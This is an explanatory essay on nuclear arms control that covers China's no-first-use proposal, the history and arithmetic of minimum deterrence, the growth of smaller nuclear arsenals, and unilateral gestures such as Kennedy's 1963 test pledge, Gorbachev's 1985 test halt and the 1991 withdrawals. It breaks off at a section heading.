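Since at least 1994, when it gave them a draft treaty, China has been asking the other nuclear states to make the promise together. It renewed the campaign in 2024. That April an American official, Mallory Stewart, reportedly said the United States was open to considering the idea. In July China submitted a paper on it to a preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggested that the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises could start with a joint political statement. The same month China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

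The review conference, due in New York in April and May 2026, was an obvious place to press the case because non-nuclear countries have long complained that the five powers do too little to disarm. But the effort looked unlikely to succeed, because the conference works by consensus and in 2022 negotiators removed a reference to no-first-use from the draft final document, which Russia then blocked for other reasons. China has a mutual no-first-use commitment with Russia, but it has not persuaded any of the other four powers to accept the treaty.

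A treaty would be somewhat harder to abandon than a declaration, but inspectors could not verify it. They can count missiles but can't check what a government will do in a future war. The proposal would also benefit China much as the Soviet offer of 1982 would have benefited the Soviet Union. China has built up large conventional forces near Taiwan and Japan, so a mutual promise would remove the American threat of first use, which Japan values, while China would give up very little. The United States could reasonably ask China to back the proposal with limits on its forces, but China has so far refused to discuss such limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in theirs.

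## How few nuclear weapons are enough, and why do small arsenals grow?

Minimum deterrence, unlike a no-first-use promise, limits how many weapons a country keeps, on the theory that an enemy who expects even modest retaliation won't attack. The US Navy made the first official case for it in the late 1950s, while developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater.

The Navy started by asking what would survive a surprise attack. The Naval Warfare Analysis Group's *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service* (1957) compared submarines with warships, disguised merchant ships and seaplanes. An enemy could always send enough aircraft to overwhelm a group of warships, but it would probably lose track of a submarine soon after it left port. The paper concluded that only submarines could be relied on to survive in small numbers, and recommended building just six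 by 1965 and keeping two or three in position to fire, mainly at Moscow.

By December 1957 Navy planners were arguing that deterrence as a whole depended on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons", according to declassified papers that Burr (2009) published in *How Much is Enough?* They estimated that the first ten warheads to arrive would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, adopted the name "finite deterrence" for this approach and wanted about 40 submarines, alongside some bombers and land-based missiles. Early in 1960 Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, heard that the Navy's Polaris missiles could destroy 232 targets, enough "to destroy all of Russia". When he asked why the country then needed its other missiles, bombers and overseas bases, defence officials told him that this was someone else's problem.

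Burke's figure of 232 was the number of warheads that had to reach their targets, though people often quote it as the size of the force he wanted. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* explains that he thought 45 submarines were necessary, with 29 always deployed, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack. Each carried 16 single-warhead missiles, so the fleet would have had 720 missiles, with 464 of them at sea, twice the number that had to reach their targets. The Navy could therefore have lost every submarine in port and half the missiles at sea and still hit every target.

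Burke also thought submarines would make an accidental war less likely. A president who feared losing his bombers and land-based missiles might have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, but with submarines at sea he could wait. Gerard Smith, who later co-wrote the 1982 article on no-first-use, made a similar proposal in January 1959 as head of policy planning at the State Department. He wanted to aim at a "finite" list of Soviet centres of control and spend the savings on conventional forces.

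The Air Force opposed all this. Its leaders wanted to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles, which required far more weapons, and they accused the Navy of giving up on winning a nuclear war. Many politicians also believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Eisenhower put the Air Force's bomber commander in charge of joint target planning, and the first joint war plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets. Burke was still making his case to a Senate committee two days before he retired in 1961, according to Air Force observers' notes cited in the National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?*

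### McNamara and Bundy

Robert McNamara set out the new Kennedy administration's objections that autumn in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. Under minimum deterrence, he explained, the United States could destroy most Soviet cities after an attack but couldn't strike back at Soviet military forces. He thought it needed to be able to do both, because deterrence might fail or a war might start by accident, and destroying the remaining Soviet weapons would then save American lives. He also feared that a force designed only for retaliation would be less able to deter Soviet attacks on allies.

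He also rejected the opposite extreme, an American force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He wrote that the Soviets could cheaply defeat any attempt to build one by hiding missiles in submarines and spreading them among hardened silos.

McNamara's figures supported the Navy's position more than his conclusion did. His staff listed about 200 urban and industrial targets for both 1965 and 1967, but their estimate of hardened Soviet missile sites rose from 200–500 to 400–1,100. A country that aims at its rival's missiles, rather than its cities and industry, needs more warheads each time the rival builds more missiles. On his most pessimistic assumptions for 1965, the force he recommended would have destroyed 69 per cent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities but only 1 per cent of the hardened missile sites.

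McNamara soon adopted a test closer to the Navy's. He called it "assured destruction", meaning the ability to absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described these percentages as a judgment, according to the State Department. Another official paper, held by the National Security Archive, suggested a threshold of 55 million people killed and more than two-thirds of industry destroyed. McNamara's analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 37 million people, 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Another 100 would raise these percentages to only 21 and 72.

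Enthoven and Smith took this as a reason to stop adding weapons, since the biggest targets would be hit first, so each additional warhead would destroy less. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said the United States had more than 2,200 warheads on alert and that 400 would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. But he treated assured destruction as a minimum for the force, and the United States never cut its arsenal to that level. The American stockpile had peaked in 1966 at more than 32,000 warheads.

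McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought deterrence needed much less. *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, 2010) quotes a 1969 article he wrote after leaving the government. Bundy argued that any leader would recognise even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". In the 1980s he named this idea "existential deterrence". On this view, nuclear weapons deter because they exist and nobody can be sure of escaping them, so the balance of forces and the details of war plans matter little.

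Existential deterrence is hard to test. The United States and the Soviet Union both had far more than ten deliverable weapons for most of the Cold War, so the record doesn't show whether ten would have been enough. But it is hard to name an American or Soviet leader who behaved as though losing ten cities would be bearable.

### Working out the number

Some simple arithmetic shows what a minimum arsenal depends on. Let *W* be the number of warheads that must reach their targets, *s* the share of the force that survives an attack, *r* the share of the survivors that work, and *p* the share of those that get through the enemy's defences. The number a country has to own is:

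*N* = *W* / (*s* × *r* × *p*)

Suppose a government wants 100 warheads to reach their targets. If half its force survives an attack, 80 per cent of the surviving warheads work and 90 per cent of those get through defences, it needs 100 / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 280 warheads. If only 10 per cent of the force survives, it needs about 1,390. The table uses the same figures for reliability and defences.

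| Share of force that survives | Warheads needed for 100 to arrive | Warheads needed for 10 to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 154 | 15 |
| 50% | 278 | 28 |
| 10% | 1,389 | 139 |
| 5% | 2,778 | 278 |

Reliability usually matters less than survival because it varies less. If reliability fell from 80 to 70 per cent in the first example, the country would need about 320 warheads. Survival can range from close to zero for bombers on a known runway to close to 100 per cent for submarines that nobody can find.

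The number of warheads that must arrive matters as much in the formula as survival does, and estimates of it have ranged from Bundy's ten to McNamara's 400. But a government decides how much retaliation is enough and can keep the same answer for decades. It has much less control over survival, which falls whenever a rival builds more accurate missiles or learns to track submarines. Once a government has settled how many warheads must arrive, the minimum therefore depends mainly on how well its forces can survive.

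In 1961, McNamara's staff estimated how many of a planned 3,440 alert weapons would reach their targets after a surprise attack. They got 2,482 on optimistic assumptions, 1,107 on middling ones and 399 on pessimistic ones. At those rates, a country that needed 100 weapons to reach their targets would have to keep about 140, 310 or 860 on alert.

The formula also gives only an average. If each of 278 warheads independently has a 36 per cent chance of arriving, then 100 will arrive on average, but fewer will arrive almost half the time. Raising the number to about 325 would make 100 arrivals nearly certain. It is much harder to guard against losses that happen together. If "half survive" means an even chance that the enemy has learned to find every submarine, putting more warheads on submarines won't help, because they will all survive or all be lost. In that case a few bombers or mobile missiles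 are worth more than additional submarines, which is a reason to keep more than one kind of weapon even in a small arsenal.

### What later proposals would aim at

After the Cold War, official and expert estimates of the minimum arsenal varied widely, and Brookings compared several of them. Harold Brown, the former defence secretary, argued in 1990 that 1,000 American warheads would be "a very stable deterrent". In 1995 the National Security Council staff proposed a strategic stockpile of 2,500, which the military chiefs rejected as too low.

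More recent proposals differ mainly in what they would threaten to destroy, and therefore in how many warheads they need.

| Proposal | Force | What it would threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, late 1950s | About 45 submarines, to put 232 warheads on target | Centres of Soviet government and industry |
| Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich, 2009 | Warheads with very low yields | Power plants, oil refineries, transport centres |
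| Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, 2010 | 311 warheads | No set list; their examples are cities |
| Erästö, 2022 | In most of the proposals she surveys, a few hundred warheads | Infrastructure and conventional forces, not cities |
| Cimbala and Korb, 2024 | Up to 1,000 or 500 deployed warheads each for the United States and Russia | Mainly infrastructure, and the means of controlling the state and its armed forces |

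Forsyth, a political scientist at a US Air Force school, and his co-authors proposed a force of 100 land-based missiles, 192 submarine missiles and 19 B-2 bombers, 311 in total. They assumed that a surprise attack might destroy half, leaving over 150, and argued that no state could withstand retaliation on that scale.

They called the loss of half the force the worst case, but under their plan an attack could destroy more than half. Four of their eight submarines would be in port at any time, and the four at sea would carry 96 missiles. If an attack destroyed everything else, about 70 warheads would arrive at the earlier rates for reliability and defences. That is far more than enough by Bundy's standard, but short of a requirement for 100. Destroying the 100 land-based missiles might take 200 warheads, a small share of the 1,796 that Russia had deployed in January 2026.

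Cimbala and Korb (2024) calculated how many warheads would survive an attack and be available for retaliation under several combinations of missiles, submarines and bombers. If the United States and Russia both had their forces on crisis alert and waited out the attack, either could retaliate with more than 500 warheads under a limit of 1,000. Under a limit of 500, the United States could retaliate with more than 300 and Russia with more than 200. These figures assume the forces had time to prepare. In a surprise attack, more submarines would be in port and no bombers would be loaded with nuclear weapons.

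Erästö objects to proposals, such as Cimbala and Korb's, that count only deployed warheads, because a country could keep thousands more in storage, as New START allowed. Blanton and Burr (2010) noted that the treaty brought the United States close to the numbers Burke had considered. This was true of launchers, since the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers was nearly the same as the 720 missiles on 45 Polaris submarines. But its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was more than twice the number those submarines would have carried. Erästö also describes a proposal to limit total explosive power to 512 kilotons, less than the combined yield of two of the 300-kiloton warheads that Forsyth and his colleagues used to illustrate the destruction of London.

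Hans Kristensen, Robert Norris and Ivan Oelrich tried to make the threat less deadly. According to Burr's summary of their 2009 report, they proposed using very low-yield weapons against the installations a modern economy needs. Losing its refineries and power plants would still hurt a country badly, but far fewer people would die at once. Erästö doubts that anyone could use nuclear weapons without killing many civilians, because targets of this kind are often near cities. The proposal also depends on enemy leaders caring enough about their economy to hold back from a war they badly want. Burke had tried to allow for leaders who did not by aiming at the Soviet government as well.

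### Objections and replies

In January 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, published "The Delicate Balance of Terror" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that simply having nuclear weapons wasn't enough to deter an attack. To retaliate, a country would need weapons that survived the attack, received the order, reached enemy territory, penetrated the defences and destroyed their targets despite any shelters. Losses at each step could reduce a large force to a small one, as in the formula above. A 1959 RAND critique of finite deterrence, which The Black Vault reproduces, argued that even large numbers of hardened missiles wouldn't guarantee enough retaliation to deter a deliberate attack.

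Wohlstetter's argument shows that the number of weapons a country has is a poor guide to how well it deters attack, but not that a country needs thousands. Supporters of minimum deterrence agree that weapons must be able to survive a first strike, which is why the Navy wanted submarines. In 2018 the US government said it knew of no credible near-term threat to its missile submarines.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press updated the objection in 2017. They calculated that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017, because missiles had become more accurate. If an attacker had aimed two such warheads at each of 300 silos, about 248 would have survived in 1985 and about 12 in 2017. They also argued that better sensors were making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

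Erästö accepts that these improvements have made small arsenals less secure, but argues that an attacker still couldn't be confident of destroying every weapon. If a country has 100 hidden missiles and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, five survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is only 0.6 per cent. With 20 missiles, that chance rises to 36 per cent. The size of an arsenal therefore matters even for existential deterrence, although a hundred or so hidden weapons may be enough. The calculation assumes that finding one missile doesn't help the attacker find the others, so a single breakthrough in tracking would undermine it.

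McNamara's worry about allies has been harder to answer. A president with a few hundred warheads couldn't hope to destroy the Russian arsenal before it was used, so he would have even less reason to start a nuclear war on Germany's behalf. Forsyth and his co-authors hardly dispute this. If a small arsenal prevents the United States from extending its protection, they write, one might think "Thank goodness", and they argue that alliances can draw a country into larger wars. They are treating the loss of the alliances as a benefit. That won't persuade anyone who values the alliances, and it would alarm governments in Berlin and Tokyo more than a cut in warheads would.

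A better reply is that a large arsenal doesn't solve the problem either, because Russia could retaliate against American cities whether the United States had 300 warheads or 3,700. Most supporters of deep cuts would also keep bombers, which the United States can fly to Europe or Asia to show support for an ally. Erästö adds that countries that feel threatened should invest in conventional forces, because threats to use them are more believable in a regional war. Such forces help mainly against small attacks, since they can't answer a Russian nuclear strike on an ally.

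Critics also say that minimum deterrence depends on threatening cities. Apart from the moral objection, they worry, as in the window of vulnerability argument, that a president who could attack only cities might not retaliate at all. Burke wanted weapons that a president could use gradually, and thought submarines would allow this because they didn't have to fire at once. He and Smith also argued that attacking missile bases would kill more people than attacking government and industrial centres, because it would require large ground-level explosions, which spread radioactive fallout over whole countries.

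Forsyth and his colleagues would use the 19 bombers in their proposed force for limited strikes and signals. This would give a president some choice, though much less than the current American force does. Cimbala and Korb argue that equal limits would leave no country with more options than the others, and that the United States would have an advantage because more of its warheads are on submarines.

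The most systematic attack on minimum deterrence came from the National Institute for Public Policy. *Minimum Deterrence* (Payne 2013), a study by former officials and commanders that Payne directed, examined eight propositions behind the idea, including the claims that small forces deter reliably, that submarines will stay invulnerable for 30 to 50 years, and that cuts help prevent other countries from getting the bomb. Payne argued that leaders see the world differently and don't all calculate as the theory expects. Some may value their own survival and instruments of power more than their cities, and may protect themselves and those instruments so well that a small arsenal can't threaten them. The United States may also need to deter several enemies at once.

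Forsyth and his colleagues invited some of this criticism when they wrote that no leader would risk retaliation by 150 warheads, which nobody can know. But the same uncertainty applies to large arsenals. If 150 warheads wouldn't deter an unusual leader, it isn't clear why 700 would, and Payne's study offers no way to tell.

Payne's argument is stronger when it concerns several enemies. To be able to deliver 100 warheads to Russia and another 100 to China, the United States would have to own about 560, assuming that half the force survived and other losses were the same as before. That is nearly twice the force Forsyth and his colleagues proposed, but far below the 3,700 in the American stockpile. The study also attributes to supporters the belief that the United States no longer needs to deter Russia and China. Payne concedes that not every proposal includes all eight propositions. Cimbala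 and Korb later planned their limits with both countries in mind.

A deeper disagreement is whether to size an arsenal by arithmetic at all. In his 2010 paper *How Much is Enough?*, Payne argued that calculating what deterrence requires by counting survivable weapons against targets reflects misplaced confidence inherited from the Cold War. He is right that the formula doesn't show whether an enemy will care about the damage. But the 2013 study recommended an arsenal large enough to be flexible, diverse and resilient, and those qualities set no upper limit, because planners could always find another contingency. Supporters of minimum deterrence can at least say which fact would change the number of weapons they recommend.

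### The countries that chose small arsenals

Most nuclear states have built arsenals far smaller than the American and Russian ones. Britain relies entirely on four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea. In 2015 it said that each would carry no more than 40 warheads. If 80 per cent of one submarine's warheads worked and 90 per cent of those got through, about 29 would arrive, fewer than a third of McNamara's lowest figure but about three times Bundy's ten. For much of the Cold War British planners judged their force by whether it could destroy Moscow, and spent heavily on decoys to get past the city's missile defences.

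France has nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft but gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. Under Charles de Gaulle, its strategists argued that a medium-sized country did not need to threaten the Soviet Union with destruction, only with more damage than conquering France would be worth. By this reasoning, the number of warheads that must reach their targets depends on what the enemy stands to gain, and fewer are needed against an enemy who wants a province than against one fighting for survival.

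India calls its policy "credible minimum deterrence" but has never published how many weapons that requires. It has to deter both Pakistan, which is close, and China, whose main cities are thousands of kilometres away, so a force ample against one may be inadequate against the other. China said in its 2019 defence white paper, which Erästö cites, that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. For decades it relied mainly on a small number of land-based missiles. It also had submarines and aircraft, but analysts didn't regard the submarines as a credible deterrent until the 2010s.

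The table gives SIPRI's estimates of total military stockpiles.

| | January 2021 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 350 | 600 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 156 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 165 | 170 |

China accounts for most of the growth. SIPRI's estimate of its stockpile nearly doubled, from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 620 in January 2026. The US Defense Department's estimate roughly tripled, from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s through 2024, and the department expects the stockpile to exceed 1,000 by 2030. With 1,000 warheads, China would still have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia, and the limits that Cimbala and Korb propose would allow it to deploy 1,000.

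Britain and France have decided to enlarge their arsenals, but these estimates don't yet show the increases. In 2010 Britain planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number ready for use. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop saying how many it had.

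### Does growth refute the doctrine?

Two explanations for the growth of China's nuclear arsenal partly fit the evidence. One is that China has abandoned minimum deterrence and wants the prestige and options of a superpower. The other, which Erästö found plausible in 2022, is that China still wants a minimum deterrent, but American weapons mean it now needs a larger arsenal to have one.

The second explanation fits the arithmetic well. If China had 280 warheads and expected 5 per cent to survive an American first strike, 14 would survive, about 11 of those would work, and about ten would get through defences that stopped one in ten, which meets Bundy's standard. On the same assumptions, an arsenal of 1,000 would deliver 36, and Chinese leaders who wanted 100 to arrive would need about 2,800.

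Missile defence makes a small force even less able to retaliate. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. That would hardly matter against a full Chinese attack, but it would be enough to engage all 11 working warheads left after a first strike. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their tests, so four together would fail about one time in twenty, and on average fewer than one of the 11 warheads would get through. Decoys might fool the interceptors, and the Pentagon might never trust its defences enough to rely on them. But a Chinese planner has to consider the possibility, especially since Trump ordered a much larger missile shield in 2025. Erästö notes that both China and Russia see American missile defences and precise conventional weapons as threats to their ability to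 retaliate.

Consistent with this explanation, China has built quieter submarines, more mobile missiles, missiles with several warheads, and gliding weapons that can fly around defences. Even the new silos could help, because an attacker aiming two warheads at each of 300 silos would need 600, about a third of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed, leaving fewer for other targets.

But silos protect missiles poorly if two accurate warheads will almost certainly destroy each one. China would have to fire the missiles early to be sure of using them, and would lose the time to think that Burke considered a main advantage of a secure force. Erästö also points out that China's new precise missiles would allow it to fight a limited nuclear war, which a purely retaliatory force doesn't need to do. Some Chinese experts have long wanted such options. China's arsenal is therefore growing somewhat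 beyond what a minimum force needs to survive, although advocates of minimum deterrence would recommend the submarines and mobile missiles.

Vulnerability to attack doesn't explain the European decisions, since British and French submarines at sea are as hard to find as they were ten years ago. Britain cited a worsening security environment, including new technological threats. That could mean better Russian missile defences, which would lower *p* in the formula. Macron announced the French decision in a speech that offered European allies a closer part in French nuclear deterrence. A country that protects others may want more weapons than one that protects only itself, which is also why the United States has always rejected a minimum. Politics surely mattered as well, since both governments wanted to show resolve after Russia's threats.

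India's increase is smaller and fits a pattern in which each country reacts to another. China responds to American accuracy and missile defence, India has tested a long-range missile that carries several warheads and could reach Chinese cities, and Pakistan responds to India. Each government can sincerely describe its arsenal as a minimum.

Growth of this kind weakens minimum deterrence as a way of limiting arms, but doesn't refute it as an account of what prevents an attack. China deterred far larger powers for decades with a few hundred warheads, and nobody has shown that its new ones make an American attack less likely. But the doctrine sets no fixed ceiling. A planner who assumes that 5 per cent of warheads would survive a first strike can justify ten times as many as one who assumes 50 per cent, and outsiders can't check which assumption he used. Still, a country that built up to American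 numbers, or bought mainly weapons for destroying the other side's silos, could no longer claim to be keeping a minimum.

If worries about survival and missile defence drive the growth, easing them may reduce arsenals more than asking China to accept a warhead ceiling. Erästö proposes that an American–Russian agreement include some limits on American missile defences, which might also reassure China, and she thinks the United States could do without its silo missiles and rely on submarines and bombers. Russia has usually demanded limits on defences before deep cuts. No American president has accepted such limits since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump's missile shield would take the country further from them.

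## Can one side stop first and wait for the other?

Forsberg asked for a halt by both superpowers because she thought Americans would reject one that bound only their own country. But under a two-sided halt, both sides can keep building until negotiators agree on its terms, which may take years. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had earlier suggested a way around this delay, in which one country would take a limited step alone, invite its rival to respond, and go further if it did. Osgood named the method, usually called GRIT, in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960) and developed it in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*.

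Osgood thought that each side's threats provoked equal threats from the other, and that conciliatory acts might spread in the same way, in what he called "an arms race in reverse".

### How the method works

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quoted several of Osgood's rules. Together with his requirement that a country keep its ability to retaliate, they give roughly this procedure:

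1. Choose a step small enough that the country could still retaliate if the rival took advantage of it.
2. Announce the step publicly before taking it, explain that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond in some form.
3. Carry it out on schedule, even if the rival has not replied or a quarrel has broken out elsewhere.
4. Keep taking small steps for a considerable time, in trade, science and law as well as weapons, without letting the rival predict the next one.
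5. If the rival responds, take bigger risks. If it doesn't, keep the risks small and eventually stop.

The last two rules conflict. A country that gives up the first time its rival doesn't respond won't find out whether the rival was just slow or suspicious, but one that continues for years without a response is disarming alone. Osgood's rules don't specify how long to wait. Bidgood, a scholar of nuclear diplomacy, notes that the ten criteria Osgood published in 1980 put much more emphasis than his earlier writing on protecting the country if its rival defected.

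The two-player example shows why a small step can be worth taking. In its Stag Hunt version, a state does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose a government puts that chance at 40 per cent, which is too low to justify a full halt. It instead takes a step a tenth of the size, with a tenth of the risk. A rival that wants a mutual halt would respond nine times in ten, and one that would rather race would respond three times in ten, to keep up appearances. A response should then raise the government's estimate to about 67 per cent, which is enough to justify the full halt. No response should lower it to about 9 per cent.

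A small first step helps a government judge its rival only if trustworthy and untrustworthy rivals respond differently when little is at stake. Bidgood cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, that the temptation to cheat increases as the stakes rise. A patient rival could reciprocate every small step and wait to cheat until the stakes were high. If both kinds of rival reciprocated nine times in ten, the government would learn nothing from a response.

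### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so." He added that this was "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" and announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after Kennedy's speech. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 25 July negotiators initialled a treaty that, according to Ploughshares' *JFK's Historic Plea for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts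 that Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman it was "the greatest speech by any American president since Roosevelt". One Ohio newspaper had called the speech an "appeasement cue".

Kennedy gave up very little. The United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground. It also kept the option of resuming atmospheric tests. According to a State Department list of documents, officials met on 18 June, eight days after the speech, to discuss test preparations, including overseas atmospheric tests and improvements at Johnston Island, an American test base in the Pacific.

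Khrushchev had several reasons to respond that had nothing to do with the pledge. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, fallout had made atmospheric tests unpopular around the world, and the Soviet Union had just completed a huge series of its own. The three governments had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. His pledge probably made it easier to finish a treaty that both sides already wanted. No one has shown that Kennedy was following Osgood's plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but that doesn't show that Kennedy read it.

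By autumn the exchange had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it in *The Kennedy Experiment*, thought it had succeeded too well, drawing more Soviet responses than Washington wanted. Soviet leaders had begun to make their own offers, and Washington had to respond or spoil the mood. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and a US election year was coming.

### Gorbachev's halt to all tests, 1985–1987

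On 28 July 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. He announced it publicly the next day.

Gorbachev then extended the halt several times, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes. In March 1986 he promised to continue until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced that the halt was over. But after the Chernobyl accident later that month, he extended it again, first to August and then to the end of the year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests.

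*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) uses American records to trace the reasons Reagan's officials had for distrust. Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some officials also believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusually large number of tests just before the new halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. Because Gorbachev made his offer public a day after writing, Reagan's advisers took it for a "grandstand call".

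But the main obstacle was that the United States wanted to keep testing, rather than distrust. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, which Time described as a striking change after 25 years of Soviet refusals. Later that month Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. He was also carrying out a large weapons programme and wanted to protect the Strategic Defense Initiative, and inspectors could not have changed those reasons for testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman calling a moratorium "not in our security interests".

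The charge of propaganda was partly right. In a secret memorandum of December 1986, translated by the Wilson Center, Soviet officials told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the halt had been of "great importance in political terms" even though the Americans had refused to join. Soviet planning papers from that year also show an interest in using test limits to constrain American work on space weapons. But the halt also alarmed some Soviet citizens, who wrote to Gorbachev about the risk of stopping alone, and he went on television to reassure them, according to an American analysis held by the Reagan Library.

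The halt revived negotiations but didn't produce a joint moratorium. The two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Reagan had wanted better verification of those treaties, so Gorbachev got talks mainly by accepting the American agenda. Some scholars also credit the halt with softening Western suspicion of Soviet motives, although its effect is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's other concessions in those years.

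### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including nuclear artillery shells. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new weapons. He said he would do all this whatever Moscow did, and asked Gorbachev to take similar steps.

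Gorbachev responded on 5 October. He promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and from submarines that did not carry ballistic missiles. Bush had asked him to stand down the long-range missiles that were due to be eliminated under START I, and Gorbachev took 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also went beyond Bush's requests by halting nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor in Moscow, announced further cuts in January 1992. START I had taken about nine years to negotiate, whereas Gorbachev responded to Bush within eight days. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* presents the exchange as an alternative model of arms control.

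Both leaders had other reasons to act. In August a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and Bush worried about who controlled thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the Soviet Union as it broke up. Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* quotes an American official who called the artillery shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen." Precise conventional weapons could do most of what the small nuclear weapons were meant to do, the US Navy was already interested in removing some of its nuclear missiles from ships, and Bush wanted to save money.

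Moscow was already receptive when Bush made his announcement. Gorbachev had been urging many of the same measures for years, the Soviet economy was failing, and an official in Moscow estimated that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush's announcement still mattered because it gave Gorbachev something to show the Soviet generals and politicians who doubted that the American offer was genuine.

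### When a rival responds

Writers on GRIT often recommend visible steps that give up little, are easy to reverse, and are aimed at a rival who wants to respond. The three cases only partly support this advice.

| | Cost to the side that moved first | Easy to reverse? | Visible to the rival? | Did the rival already want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Very low | Yes | Yes, because fallout spreads | Largely |
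| Gorbachev, 1985 | Moderate | Yes | Mostly, through earthquake sensors | No |
| Bush, 1991 | Moderate, for weapons the armed forces mostly no longer needed | No, once workers had dismantled the warheads | Partly | Yes |

Only the last column separates the failure from the two successes. Easy reversal seems to matter least, since Bush's step was the hardest to undo and got the fullest response. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because a rival has more reason to believe them. Steps that give up little are safer but easier to fake. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang applied this theory of costly signals to no-first-use.

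The size of the sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, since Gorbachev gave up more by halting tests than Kennedy did and got much less in return. Bidgood and Revill suggest that timing matters, because a government in the middle of building new weapons has more to lose by stopping. Later events support them. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced a new halt, much like his 1985 one, which helped to prompt American legislation for a temporary halt. When Bush signed it a year later, most of Reagan's new weapons were finished, so the United States had less to lose. By this standard the 2020s are a bad time for nuclear gestures, because the nuclear states are modernising their forces and some are enlarging them.

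These three cases suggest that a unilateral step rarely makes a rival want restraint. If the rival already wants it, the step can help it act quickly, without years of bargaining over how to count different weapons. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, though, and people remember the steps that got a response more readily than those that didn't.

A rival can exploit the first step. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted laboratory. The Soviet Union still expanded its secret programme. The United States lost little militarily, because Nixon's advisers had already judged the weapons to be of little value and it could still retaliate with nuclear ones. Osgood's rule that a country should keep its ability to retaliate limits the damage from exploitation but doesn't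 prevent it. The rule also limits first steps to weapons a country can spare.

### What became of the 1991 promises

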